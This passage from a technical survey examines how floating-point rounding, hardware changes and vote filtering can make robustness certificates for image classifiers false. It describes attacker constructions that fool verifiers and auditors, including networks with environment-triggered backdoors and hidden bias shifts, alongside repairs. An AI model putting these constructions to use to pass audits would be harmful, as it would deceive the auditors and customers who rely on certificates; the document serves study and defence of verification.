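Rounding a noisy input does not by itself invalidate a certificate. If a program could add an exact Gaussian sample ε to x without error and round only the result, the base classifier's vote would be F(rnd(x + ε)), where rnd rounds a real number to the nearest floating-point number. Rounding is a fixed function, so rounding and then applying F is also a fixed function of x + ε. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including this one, so the certificate would be valid for it without correction.

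Real programs round twice. The sampler returns noise that is already a floating-point number, at best rnd(ε), and the addition rounds again. The base classifier receives

x ⊕ rnd(ε) = rnd(x + rnd(ε)).

The inner rounding acts on ε before x is added, so x + rnd(ε) is not a Gaussian sample around x. It lies on a grid shifted by x, and the outer rounding does not always remove that shift. No fixed function of x + ε gives the same values, so the proof does not apply.

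In the example, 210/255 and a noise value of about −0.72 both have magnitudes between 0.5 and 1, where float64 numbers are multiples of 2⁻⁵³. Their sum, about 0.1, must therefore also be a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. Float64 numbers around 0.1 have a spacing of 2⁻⁵⁶, which is eight times finer, so adding such noise to 210/255 can produce only one in eight of them. If the input is 0, the noisy copy equals the noise value, and all of them can occur. F_a in effect checks whether the last three bits are zero.

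This also explains the 46%. With the input at 0, every noise value above about 0.32 (26% of the samples) passes the test, apart from a negligible few far out in the tail, because its difference from 210/255 fits the format exactly. Smaller and negative noise values pass only if their last bits happen to fit, which adds another 20 percentage points.

Nearby brightness values are also distinguishable. A pixel value of about 0.8 is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, while float64 holds only multiples of 2⁻⁵² between −1.8 and −1. When noise in that range is added to the pixel value, the sum lies between −1 and −0.2 and is exact, so whether it is an odd or even multiple of 2⁻⁵³ depends only on the pixel value. Changing the pixel value by 1/255 switches the sum between odd and even about half the time. With σ = 1, about 12% of noise values fall between −1.8 and −1, which is far more than G_a requires.

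*Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mechanism in differential privacy. It proves that for any two float64 numbers x and y, with x not zero, the rounded sum x ⊕ y is a multiple of half the spacing at x. If y is negative and its magnitude is more than about half that of x, then y is itself a multiple of half that spacing, and so is the sum. Otherwise the sum is at least half as large as x, and all numbers at least that large are multiples of half the spacing. The spacing depends on x, so the set of values the sum can take does too.

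One application is a noisy count whose true value is 0 or 1. If the count is 1, every output is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. If it is 0, the output is the noise itself, which may not be a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, and any output that is not proves that the count was 0. In three open-source privacy libraries, about a quarter of the outputs from 0 revealed the count this way when the Laplace noise had scale 1.

Two of these libraries, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP, already used arbitrary-precision arithmetic to generate noise without the gaps and repeats that Mironov had found. They were still vulnerable because they added the noise to the answer in floating point. Better samplers alone would not make a smoothing certificate valid either.

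Haney and colleagues fixed the problem by giving their sampler the true answer as its centre. The sampler then returns the noisy value already rounded, and no addition follows. This corresponds to the harmless order, with a single rounding at the end. The sound version of smoothing uses the same idea.

### Noisy copies that hardly overlap

The theorem needs the noise distributions around neighbouring inputs to overlap, but for images in floating-point arithmetic the overlap can almost vanish.

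Working one pixel at a time, Voráček and Hein estimated the probability that a noisy copy of a pixel value a is also reachable from another value b, choosing the b within two brightness steps of a that minimizes this probability. With σ = 1 and a of at least 5/255, the minimum was always below 0.99, and for most values of a it was lower still.

A probability of 0.99 for one pixel value sounds reassuring. But take an image in which at least half of the 3,072 numbers are that bright, and change each of those by the best choice. The noise on different positions is independent, so the probability that a noisy copy of the original is also reachable from the changed image is at most

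0.99¹⁵³⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The two images differ by at most two brightness steps at 1,536 positions, a distance of about 0.31. In real arithmetic, with σ = 1, their Gaussian distributions would overlap by about 88%. In floating-point arithmetic, 100,000 noisy copies of the original image have only about a 2% chance of including any that the changed image could also have produced.

Without some assumption about the base classifier, the votes around one image contain almost no information about the votes around the other. A safety margin might absorb the small shift caused by an error in a bound or a radius formula, but subtracting a margin from a radius of 3.81 does not help if the adversarial example lies at 0.09. A finer number format does not help either, since the example at 210/255 already uses float64 and the test works on the last bits of any format.

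### What this means for ordinary networks

The theorem guarantees soundness for every base classifier, and the constructions prove that the standard procedure does not meet that guarantee. They do not show that published certificates for ordinary networks are false, and there are reasons to think few are.

M, G_a and F_a are designed only to detect rounding. To do the same, a trained network would have to change its label because of a difference in the last bit of its input, around one part in ten million in float32, and do so consistently for one input but not for its neighbours. Training does not encourage this, and the simplicity of F_a does not seem to be strong evidence that trained networks would behave this way, because they add and subtract but do not normally check whether two nearly equal numbers are identical.

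Voráček and Hein compared the standard procedure with their sound one on trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found no substantial difference in the radii. This suggests that rounding the noisy input hardly affects the votes of such networks. They did not look for adversarial examples inside the standard radii, and they note that the lack of a counterexample proves nothing. Jin and colleagues reported successful attacks on smoothed networks that nobody had tampered with, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them.

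The constructions are also fragile. Voráček and Hein, who tested them in single and double precision, warn that every step must use the same precision. If a program divides the brightness values by 255 in float32 and then converts the results to float64, the last bits are lost and the constructions will probably fail. An auditor could therefore disable these particular classifiers by accident. Mixing precisions would still be a poor defence, because the statement that Haney and colleagues proved applies to any two float64 numbers, wherever they come from, and a supplier who knows the auditor's code can write a test to match it.

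Whether the loophole matters therefore depends on who supplies the classifier. The practical risk looks small for a researcher who certifies her own network. A body that certifies other people's products should not use the standard procedure, because it has to expect suppliers who benefit from a false certificate. Some recent research still leaves the loophole open. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) recertifies a released CIFAR-10 model and cites Voráček and Hein, but explicitly makes no claim of soundness against adversarial uses of floating point.

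### Coarse rounding as a partial repair

One could try to keep the standard procedure and allow for the rounding error, which is around 10⁻⁸ per noisy pixel value in float32 and 10⁻⁴ in float16. Since nobody controls this error, Voráček and Hein suggest treating it as an attack that can shift each pixel value by that much. A vote for label A would count only if the base classifier returned A for every possible shift.

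Proving this for a deep network is hard. The simplest Lipschitz bound for the network is the product of its layers' bounds. For the 50- and 110-layer networks that researchers usually smooth, Voráček and Hein put this product between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰. The bound therefore allows an input error of only 10⁻⁸ to change the output by 10²² or more.

Rounding the noisy input to a much coarser grid before it reaches the network avoids the need for such a bound. Rounding every pixel value to a step of about 10⁻², for example, removes the last bits, which F_a relies on. An error of 10⁻⁸ can then change the rounded value only if the noisy value lies within 10⁻⁸ of the midpoint between two grid points. The chance of this is about 10⁻⁸/10⁻², or one in a million, for each pixel value.

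An image has many pixel values, and one doubtful value makes the whole noisy copy doubtful. The probability that a copy contains none is

- (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁷² ≈ 0.997 for CIFAR-10, and
- (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ≈ 0.86 for ImageNet.

To be safe, the program has to count every doubtful copy as a vote against the label. On CIFAR-10 this has little effect at moderate radii, but it lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to about 2.7σ, because the procedure loses at least 0.3% of its votes. On ImageNet the procedure loses 14% of its votes, so no certified radius could exceed about 1.1σ, even if the network gave the same answer on every copy. In float16 the chance that a given pixel value makes its copy doubtful rises to about one in a hundred. Practically every copy is then doubtful, even on CIFAR-10, so the method certifies nothing.

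Most of this loss comes from adding the noise in single precision. If the program drew and added the noise in float64, rounded to the coarse grid, and only then converted the result to float32 for the network, the error would be around 10⁻¹⁶. By the same estimate, only about one or two ImageNet copies in a billion would be doubtful.

The certificate would apply only to the network with the rounding step in front of it, so anyone who uses the classifier would have to keep that step in place. The estimate also covers only the error of the addition, not the errors of the library's Gaussian sampler, so Voráček and Hein keep the grid but replace the sampler as well.

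## Rounding inside the network and changes of hardware

After adding the noise, the program runs the network, which performs millions of rounded multiplications and additions. Whether this rounding can make a certificate false depends on which function the certificate covers.

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier F, so a smoothing certificate covers whatever function the machine computes, rounding errors included. If the machine returns class B on a noisy copy of the input where exact arithmetic would give class A, B is still the correct vote.

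Most deterministic verifiers and Lipschitz certificates give guarantees for the network in exact real arithmetic, but computers run it in floating point. Suppose class A's score exceeds class B's by at least 0.0000005 everywhere within the radius, so a verifier correctly certifies A. If rounding lowers the difference by 0.000001 at an input where it is close to that bound, the computer returns B and the certificate is false.

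### Certifying on one machine and predicting on another

Smoothing certifies the function F that the machine computes, so the certificate no longer holds if F changes. Users often change F without changing the weights, by certifying in float32 and then running the model in float16 for speed, or by moving it from a research computer to another graphics processor.

Even a single library can contain several versions of F. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, ran five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. On the MNIST test images of handwritten digits, the implementations' outputs usually differed after the first layer. Batch size can also affect which version runs, since PyTorch has an option that times several algorithms for each new input size and keeps the fastest. A program that certifies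 with 1,000 copies per batch and predicts with 100 may therefore run different code for each.

Frameworks also differ in how they treat very small numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that TensorFlow replaces results below the normal range (2⁻¹²⁶ in float32) with zero in float32 and float64 but not in float16, and that it offers no supported way to turn this off.

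The effect on the radius is easy to bound. Let F′ be the base classifier on the new machine, and suppose it disagrees with F on at most a share q of the noisy copies of x. Then F′ returns A with probability at least p − q, and the theorem gives a radius of

σΦ⁻¹(p − q).

For a unanimous vote out of 100,000, the radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.58σ if q is 0.0001, to 3.07σ if q is 0.001, and to 2.32σ if q is 0.01. If p is only just above 1/2, the certificate disappears.

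The experiments of Jia and Rinard allow a rough estimate of q. In their small float32 networks, a search could always change the label when the top score led by less than about 10⁻⁶. If the lead on noisy copies typically varies over a few units, about one copy in a million falls that close to a tie, and changing the graphics processor hardly affects the radius. Float16 rounds 8,192 times more coarsely, which raises the estimate to nearly one in a hundred, and the largest radii could then be overstated by more than σ. Deeper networks accumulate more error, so their q may be higher.

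Measuring q takes as many runs of F′ as certifying F′ directly, so it is simpler to count the votes with the precision, library version, batch size and hardware that the product will use. On some graphics processors the order of addition varies from run to run. The certificate still holds if each vote's order is drawn independently from the same distribution, because the theorem allows F to be random. But if the program selects one algorithm at startup, all 100,000 votes come from that choice, and restarting the program may produce a different F.

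### False certificates from complete verifiers

Early research on deterministic verifiers rarely discussed floating-point errors, and Jia and Rinard set out to show that an attacker could exploit them. They trained two small convolutional networks to resist attacks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They measured the size of an attack by the largest change to any pixel value instead of by L2 distance, and limited it to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

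They targeted MIPVerify, which translates a network into linear constraints with a binary variable for each ReLU unit that might be on or off. A commercial solver then searches the whole region for the smallest lead the original label has over any other. If that lead is positive, no adversarial example exists in the region; otherwise the solver returns one. Researchers call a verifier complete if it always settles the question this way.

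Completeness leaves no slack for rounding. An image that MIPVerify only just certifies has a worst-case lead of almost zero, and a tiny error can make it negative. Jia and Rinard looked for such cases in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify still certifies it but rejects a copy whose brightness factor is less than 10⁻⁷ lower.
2. Use the verifier to find an image in the allowed region whose lead is within 10⁻⁷ of the smallest.
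3. Change patches of that image at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, and keep each change that lowers the lead on the implementation under attack.

They started from 32 certified test images of each dataset and attacked all five implementations, which makes 320 cases. They found an adversarial example inside the certified region in 82 of them:

| Convolution | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
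| Matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch default, ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
| Standard library routine, graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, graphics processor | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm runs faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82. An image that fails on one implementation often passes on another, so a certificate that holds on the auditor's machine may not hold on the customer's.

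These counts come from images that Jia and Rinard had moved to the edge of certification, so they do not measure how many ordinary certificates are false. A test with CROWN suggests that few are. CROWN is an incomplete verifier, so it bounds the outputs loosely and sometimes cannot decide. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its bounds were loose enough to cover the rounding error.

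The loose bounds give no protection if the attacker designs the network. When a ReLU unit is always on, verifiers usually merge it with the next layer by multiplying the weights in advance. The machine runs the layers one after another, so it rounds differently. Jia and Rinard built a small network with a final neuron u whose bias is exactly the negative of the largest value its weighted inputs can reach in the region. In real arithmetic u is always 0, and the label depends on whether u exceeds 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network, but random changes to the input produced a rounding error large enough to change the label on all five implementations.

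A score of 10⁻⁷ would look odd to an inspector, but the attacker can multiply the scores by 10⁷ and clip them to the range from −2 to 2. The attacker can also spread the factor of 10⁷ over several layers that each multiply by 10.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited rounding in the solver of a complete verifier. They built networks that the verifier certified as robust, although the networks contained a backdoor that let a trigger in the input change the label. Jin and colleagues later attacked a mixed-integer verifier and β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN.

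Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a radius of 0.1 and certifying only 0.09999, because nobody has proved that any particular margin is enough, and an attacker who controls the weights can scale up the error. They prefer verifiers that account for rounding in both the network and their own arithmetic, and they ask for a statement of which implementations each verifier covers. A verifier that accounts for plain sums of products does not cover Winograd convolution or a chip with lower precision.

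Quantization can remove the error altogether. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. Suppose the total error of the computed sum is at most E. If s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact sum on any machine that stays within this error limit. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. However, the network has to work with coarse numbers, and Jia and Rinard note that training robust networks of this kind has been studied much less.

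### Networks that recognise the machine

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic throughout can avoid the weakness that Zombori and colleagues exploited. Its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact real arithmetic, despite the verifier's own rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this theoretical soundness. They argue that it does not imply practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain the output that the deployed machine computes.

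A single neuron shows why. Let it add the three numbers 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, whose true sum is 1. In float32 the numbers just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) are spaced 2 apart, so the order matters:

- (1 ⊕ 16,777,216) ⊖ 16,777,216 = 0
- 1 ⊕ (16,777,216 ⊖ 16,777,216) = 1

In float64 both orders give 1. A verifier that works in float64, or adds in the second order, gets the interval [1, 1]. That interval is correct for the network in real arithmetic, but a machine that adds in the first order in float32 gets 0, which is outside it.

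An attacker can use this neuron, whose output is d, as a switch. The attacker adds a ReLU unit that computes max(0, 1 − d), then adds 1,000 times that unit's output to the score of a wrong label. In real arithmetic the unit always outputs 0, so the network's scores don't change and every certificate for the original network remains valid. On a machine where d is 0, the modified network predicts the wrong label on almost every input.

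Szász and colleagues built networks on this principle. Murray describes them as backdoors triggered by the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the precision, instead of by an input. A network with the same weights behaves normally in one environment and swaps the classes in another. The construction provably misleads every sound verifier that Szász and colleagues knew of, including those that correctly round their intervals outward.

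The switch can also void certificates from smoothing. If d is 1 on the auditor's machine, the auditor counts honest votes and issues a correct certificate for the function that machine computes. The customer's machine may compute d = 0, in which case q is close to 1 and the certificate does not hold there. A dishonest supplier could achieve the same effect with code that checks the name of the graphics processor, but an auditor who accepts only weights for a standard network would exclude that code. The same auditor would not exclude the switch, because it consists of ordinary weights.

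### An exact certifier for a rounded network

Lipschitz certificates seemed to have some natural protection because they usually understate the robust radius by a wide margin. Murray tested whether this margin is enough. He started from a certifier that he, Tobler and Syeda had developed and proved correct with a computer-checked proof. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding, but it assumes that the network also runs in real arithmetic.

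The certifier works with the margin, which is the score of the winning label minus the score of a competing label j. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU unit never increases the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the spectral norms of the hidden layers by the length of the difference between the two labels' output weights gives a Lipschitz constant L. The margin can change by at most L times the distance the input moves, so the certifier accepts a radius ε if, for every competing label,

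margin > L · ε.

With L = 2 and ε = 0.3, for example, the winning label must lead by more than 0.6.

Murray examined three ordinary float32 networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. He first looked for false certificates at any radius. He started from a test image, moved to a nearby point with a different label, and narrowed the line segment between them until he had two points on opposite sides of the boundary, one certified at a radius that reached the other. He collected 30 such pairs for each network and checked them all in exact arithmetic.

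The radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in float32. For the same networks, they were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in float16 and between 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in float64. The certifier is therefore unsound in all three formats, but in float32 and float64 only at radii too small for any user to ask for.

He then searched for false certificates at the usual radii, 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. For every certified test image, the attack looked for another image within the radius, with whole brightness steps, that the float32 network labels differently. It ran 200 steps from each of five starting points and found no such image on any of the three networks. A failed attack is weak evidence that none exist, but the size of the rounding errors also helps explain the result. To overturn a certificate, the errors must exceed both the slack with which the image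 passed the check and the amount by which L overstates the change in the margin. In these networks the errors are tiny and most images pass with ample slack.

The protection disappears when an attacker controls the weights. Murray added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and a bias to the output layer that subtracts the effect. In real arithmetic the two biases cancel, apart from a small effect on which ReLU units are active. L does not change, since a bias shifts a function without making it steeper.

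In float32 the cancellation is incomplete. Numbers just below 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding the bias rounds away the finer part of each neuron's value. Multiplying these large values by the output weights and adding the products causes further errors of similar relative size. The final subtraction removes the million but leaves the errors, which are about a million times larger than in the original network.

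| Network | Added bias | Certified images refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered MNIST network labels 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the exact certifier still certifies 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. The other two networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Since the attack may miss adversarial examples, the true numbers of false certificates could be higher.

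This demonstration is more worrying than Jia and Rinard's darkened images because the certified inputs are unmodified test images, the radii are the standard ones, and only the network's biases are changed. Anyone inspecting the weights would notice a bias of 1,000,000, though an attacker might disguise it, as Jia and Rinard disguised their scaling factor. A certifier that considers only the real-arithmetic network cannot distinguish the altered network from the original, however precisely it calculates.

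### Adding the rounding error to the check

The executed network has no useful Lipschitz constant, so a larger L would not solve the problem. Its output changes in small jumps, and these need not shrink as two inputs get closer together. Murray therefore keeps L for the real-arithmetic network and bounds the difference between the two networks separately.

The argument goes from the executed network to the real-arithmetic one and back. Let E_centre be the most that rounding can change the margin at the certified input x, and E_ball the most it can change the margin anywhere within ε of x. For any input x′ in that region:

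1. The executed margin at x′ is at least the real margin at x′ minus E_ball.
2. The real margin at x′ is at least the real margin at x minus L · ε.
3. The real margin at x is at least the executed margin at x minus E_centre.

Chaining the three gives the new check:

executed margin at x > L · ε + E_centre + E_ball.

If it holds for every competing label, the executed network returns the same label throughout the region.

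Murray computes the two error terms layer by layer. D bounds the distance between a layer's executed output and its output in real arithmetic. It starts at 0 because the network receives the input exactly as the format stores it. At each layer, Murray multiplies the previous layer's D by roughly the current layer's spectral norm and adds the rounding error from that layer's sums.

For a sum of n products, the new error is at most about n · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding (2⁻²⁴ in float32). This bound holds for any order of addition, so it covers hardware that sums differently. It also grows with the size of the products, so the altered networks get huge error terms. For the switch neuron above, with its weight of 16,777,216, the bound would be larger than the sum.

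The bound fails if any intermediate result overflows (exceeds the largest number in the format). Before using the bound for a layer, the certifier checks that no input in the region could cause an overflow. It also rejects networks in which n · u is 1 or more. In float16, u is 2⁻¹¹, so a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 input values has n · u = 1.5 in its first layer.

Murray's certifier must also control its own rounding, especially in the spectral norms. The common power iteration method approaches a spectral norm from below, so it can make L too small and the radius too large. Gram iteration instead approaches the norm from above, by replacing a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeating this k times. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and takes k square roots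 to undo the squaring.

The square roots shrink the overestimate rapidly. The Frobenius norm of a matrix with 512 rows is at most √512, or about 23, times its spectral norm. After 12 rounds the overestimate is at most a factor of

23^(1/4,096) ≈ 1.0008.

The earlier certifier ran this iteration in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs the matrix products in float64, bounds the error of each and adds that bound to the result. The computation for the whole CIFAR-10 network takes 19.5 seconds and agrees with the exact version to about ten digits.

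### What the rounding terms cost

The new check is stricter, so it certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured this reduction in float32 on the three networks above and three others, one for HIGGS (a particle physics dataset) and two for EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits). The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each certifier certifies and labels correctly. It also includes GPUPoly, the graphics processor version of the DeepPoly method in the verifier ERAN. To Murray's knowledge, GPUPoly is the only other public verifier that is sound for floating-point execution and has handled networks of this size.

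| Test set | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, worst-case bounds | Murray, with float64 measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| HIGGS | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 | – | – |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
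| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

Only CIFAR-10 loses a large share. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point, so network size does not explain the difference. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while L · ε grows with the radius. Murray's starting bound for the input length is 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST. Rounding is therefore the larger term when the radius is small compared with the input.

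The measurements in the fourth column recover much of the loss. Before releasing a network, a developer can run it at x in float64 and compare the output with the float32 output. The measured difference, plus a small allowance for float64 rounding, replaces the worst-case bound at x. The float64 run also gives the actual size of the activations, which tightens the bound for the rest of the region.

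The comparison with GPUPoly needs some care because the tools certify different regions. ERAN limits the change to each pixel value, so Murray gave it a box that fits inside his L2 ball, which is an easier task. Its original float32 setting certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, mainly because its single-precision arithmetic loses too much precision. Murray therefore wrote a variant that calculates in float64 and allows for float32 rounding in the network's multiplications but not fully in its additions. This variant, shown in the last column, is too lenient to be sound and still loses most of its certificates on three networks. Murray was comparing GPUPoly with his own tool, but his choices mostly favour GPUPoly. His certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 for GPUPoly on a data-centre graphics processor.

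Neither tool loses anything to rounding in float64, but in float16 the worst-case errors exceed every margin, so neither tool certifies any images. Smoothing can certify a float16 network because its votes already include the float16 errors that occur, provided the program handles the noise soundly and the product runs the network in the same way.

Murray's new certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found, though on CIFAR-10 in float16 it rejected the whole network. It certified nothing on the three altered networks at the standard radii. He proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof, taking ten standard properties of the spectral norm as axioms. The proofs cover the formulas, including the float64 Gram iteration, but not the certifier itself, about 2,000 lines of Python that could still contain a mistake. Murray confirmed that the certifier's real-arithmetic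 part exactly reproduces the output of the earlier verified certifier on three networks. He developed both the proofs and the program with AI coding tools under his direction. This matters less for the proofs, which Rocq checks, as long as the definitions and theorem statements mean what he intended.

The certificates also hold only for the execution he modelled, with fully connected layers, ReLU units and a separate rounding to the nearest number after every operation. To match this, he ran the networks with his own simple code on one processor thread instead of in TensorFlow. An extension proved on paper, but not yet checked in Rocq, covers machines that replace very small results with zero. Many processors combine a multiplication and an addition and round only once, which should give smaller errors but falls outside the proofs. The proofs also exclude Winograd convolution and special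 low-precision chips, so a customer who moves the network to such hardware needs a new analysis.

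## Discarded votes, varying noise levels and classifiers with memory

The smoothing proof requires the same fixed rule for every noisy copy and the same noise level σ at every input. Code can break these requirements without any rounding error if it discards some of the votes, chooses σ separately for each input, or runs a base classifier whose answer depends on earlier calls or on the other copies in its batch.

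### Discarding uncertain votes

An image classifier usually returns a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its label. Low-confidence votes are often wrong, so *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) drops them before the count, both for images and for graph nodes, such as accounts in a payment network. Its image program discards every noisy copy classified with a confidence of 0.9 or less and computes the bound p from the kept votes alone.

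On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the reported share of test images certified with the correct label at radius 0.5 rose from 41.0% to 67.1%. The filter added 13 minutes to a two-hour test run. A rival method, which first cleans each noisy copy with an image-generating model, reached 55.4% and took almost 95 hours. Lai and colleagues also state a theorem that any filter that uses only the noisy copy leaves the radius formula valid.

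Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that this theorem is wrong. Suppose the filter keeps 1,000 of 10,000 noisy copies, and the classifier labels 900 of those A and 100 B. A has 90% of the kept votes, so the standard formula gives a radius of 1.28σ (ignoring sampling error). But only 9% of all the copies are both kept and labelled A.

The smoothing proof needs the 9%, because it compares how probable one fixed set of points is around x and around x + δ. The points that the filter keeps and F labels A form such a set. The share of kept votes is a ratio,

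P(kept and labelled A) / P(kept),

and its denominator also changes when the centre moves.

The proof in *AuditVotes* misapplies the Neyman–Pearson lemma. With the numbers above, it compares a half-space that has probability 0.9 around x with the set of points that are kept and labelled A. The lemma requires that set to have a probability of at least 0.9 around x, but it has 0.09. The proof later divides the probabilities of A and B at x + δ by the same chance of keeping a copy. That step is correct, but it does not account for the chance of keeping a copy at x, which the earlier step left out.

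### A filter on a line

Khilji and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. The input is a single number u, and σ = 1. The network's confidence exceeds 0.9 only when u is below −1, where it returns label 0, or above 1, where it returns label 1. The filter discards everything in between. With the noise centred at −0.1,

- P(kept and labelled 0) = Φ(−0.9) ≈ 0.184, and
- P(kept and labelled 1) = Φ(−1.1) ≈ 0.136.

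Label 0 therefore gets 0.184/(0.184 + 0.136), or 0.5757, of the kept votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.191. But the two labels tie by symmetry at 0, which is 0.1 from the input, and label 1 wins at the point 0.01, which is still well inside the claimed radius.

Without the filter, label 0 would get Φ(0.1) = 0.540 of the votes, and the formula would give the correct radius, 0.1. The filter leaves the boundary where it was and only inflates the share of votes. A stricter filter inflates it further:

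| Values the filter keeps | Copies kept | Label 0's share of kept votes | Claimed radius | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.540 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Beyond ±1 | 32% | 0.576 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Beyond ±2 | 4.7% | 0.617 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Beyond ±3 | 0.28% | 0.659 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The error can be much larger for other centres. If the filter keeps only values beyond ±3 and the centre is −0.7, label 0 gets 99% of the kept votes and the formula gives a radius of 2.33, more than three times the distance to the boundary.

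Khilji and colleagues prove that a formula giving a smaller radius would not help. For any share of the kept votes between 1/2 and 1, some filter produces that share at a point arbitrarily close to the boundary. A program that knows only σ and the shares of kept votes therefore cannot certify any positive radius for arbitrary filters. The extreme cases are theoretical, because a filter that brings the boundary very close keeps almost no copies, leaving the program too few votes.

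### Counting the discarded copies

The repair changes only the certificate. At any given input, dividing every label's probability by the same number does not change which label leads, so the filtered classifier can stay as it is. The program counts the discarded copies in the total and uses the more general form of the theorem, with a bound for the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

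Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a copy is kept and labelled A, and p_B is an upper bound on the same probability for the strongest competitor. After the centre moves by a distance d, A's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and the competitor's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). These bounds are equal at d = R. In the example on the line, the formula gives the exact distance, (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, for every row of the table. For the filter that keeps one copy in ten, it gives 0.49σ instead of 1.28σ.

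The usual shortcut of setting the runner-up's bound to 1 − p_A is still valid, but it counts every discarded copy as a vote for the competitor. If the filter discards more than half of the copies, p_A is below 1/2 and the program always abstains. Khilji and colleagues therefore compute two other bounds on the competitor and use the smaller. One comes from the count of each competing label. The other, which Sheikholeslami and colleagues introduced in 2022, comes from the number of copies that are discarded or labelled A, because no competitor can have more votes than there are remaining copies. The program has to split α among these bounds.

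The same repair applies when a program loses copies by accident. Copies that the program skips because they cause an overflow still belong in the total. Drawing replacements until there are 100,000 kept votes does not help, because the program is still estimating the ratio. Skipping copies is harmless only if the reason has nothing to do with their content, such as a random machine crash.

### The released AuditVotes classifier

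Khilji and colleagues found the error in both the proof and the released code. One function filters the predictions by confidence before counting them. The certification function then replaces the requested number of copies with the number of votes kept, computes the Clopper–Pearson bound from that number and puts the result into σΦ⁻¹(p).

They reran the released CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-110 with σ = 0.25, on all 10,000 test images, with 100 copies to choose the label, 10,000 to estimate its probability and α = 0.001. They also tested it on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,021 newer images made to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set. The filter kept 49% of the noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-10.1. The table shows the percentage of images certified with the correct label:

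| Test set and radius | Kept votes only (released code) | Discarded copies in the total | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 68.4 | 51.5 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 60.1 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.7 | 44.1 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 0.5 | 44.1 | 17.5 | 24.0 |

The second and third columns of figures rest on a valid proof, and in every row filtering does worse than not filtering. When Khilji and colleagues tried nine confidence thresholds on 1,000 test images, not filtering was the best choice, and that result held on the other 9,000 images. For this network, the filter's whole gain came from the invalid formula.

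The first column is seven points below the published figure at radius 0.5 (60.1% against 67.1%). Khilji and colleagues do not claim an exact reproduction, because the released code does not fix a random seed. But a different seed could hardly shift an average over 10,000 images by seven points, so something else in the set-up probably differs, perhaps the choice of test images.

An unproved radius can still be correct, so they also searched for inputs inside the claimed radii with a different label. They fixed the protocol before running the network on CIFAR-10.1:

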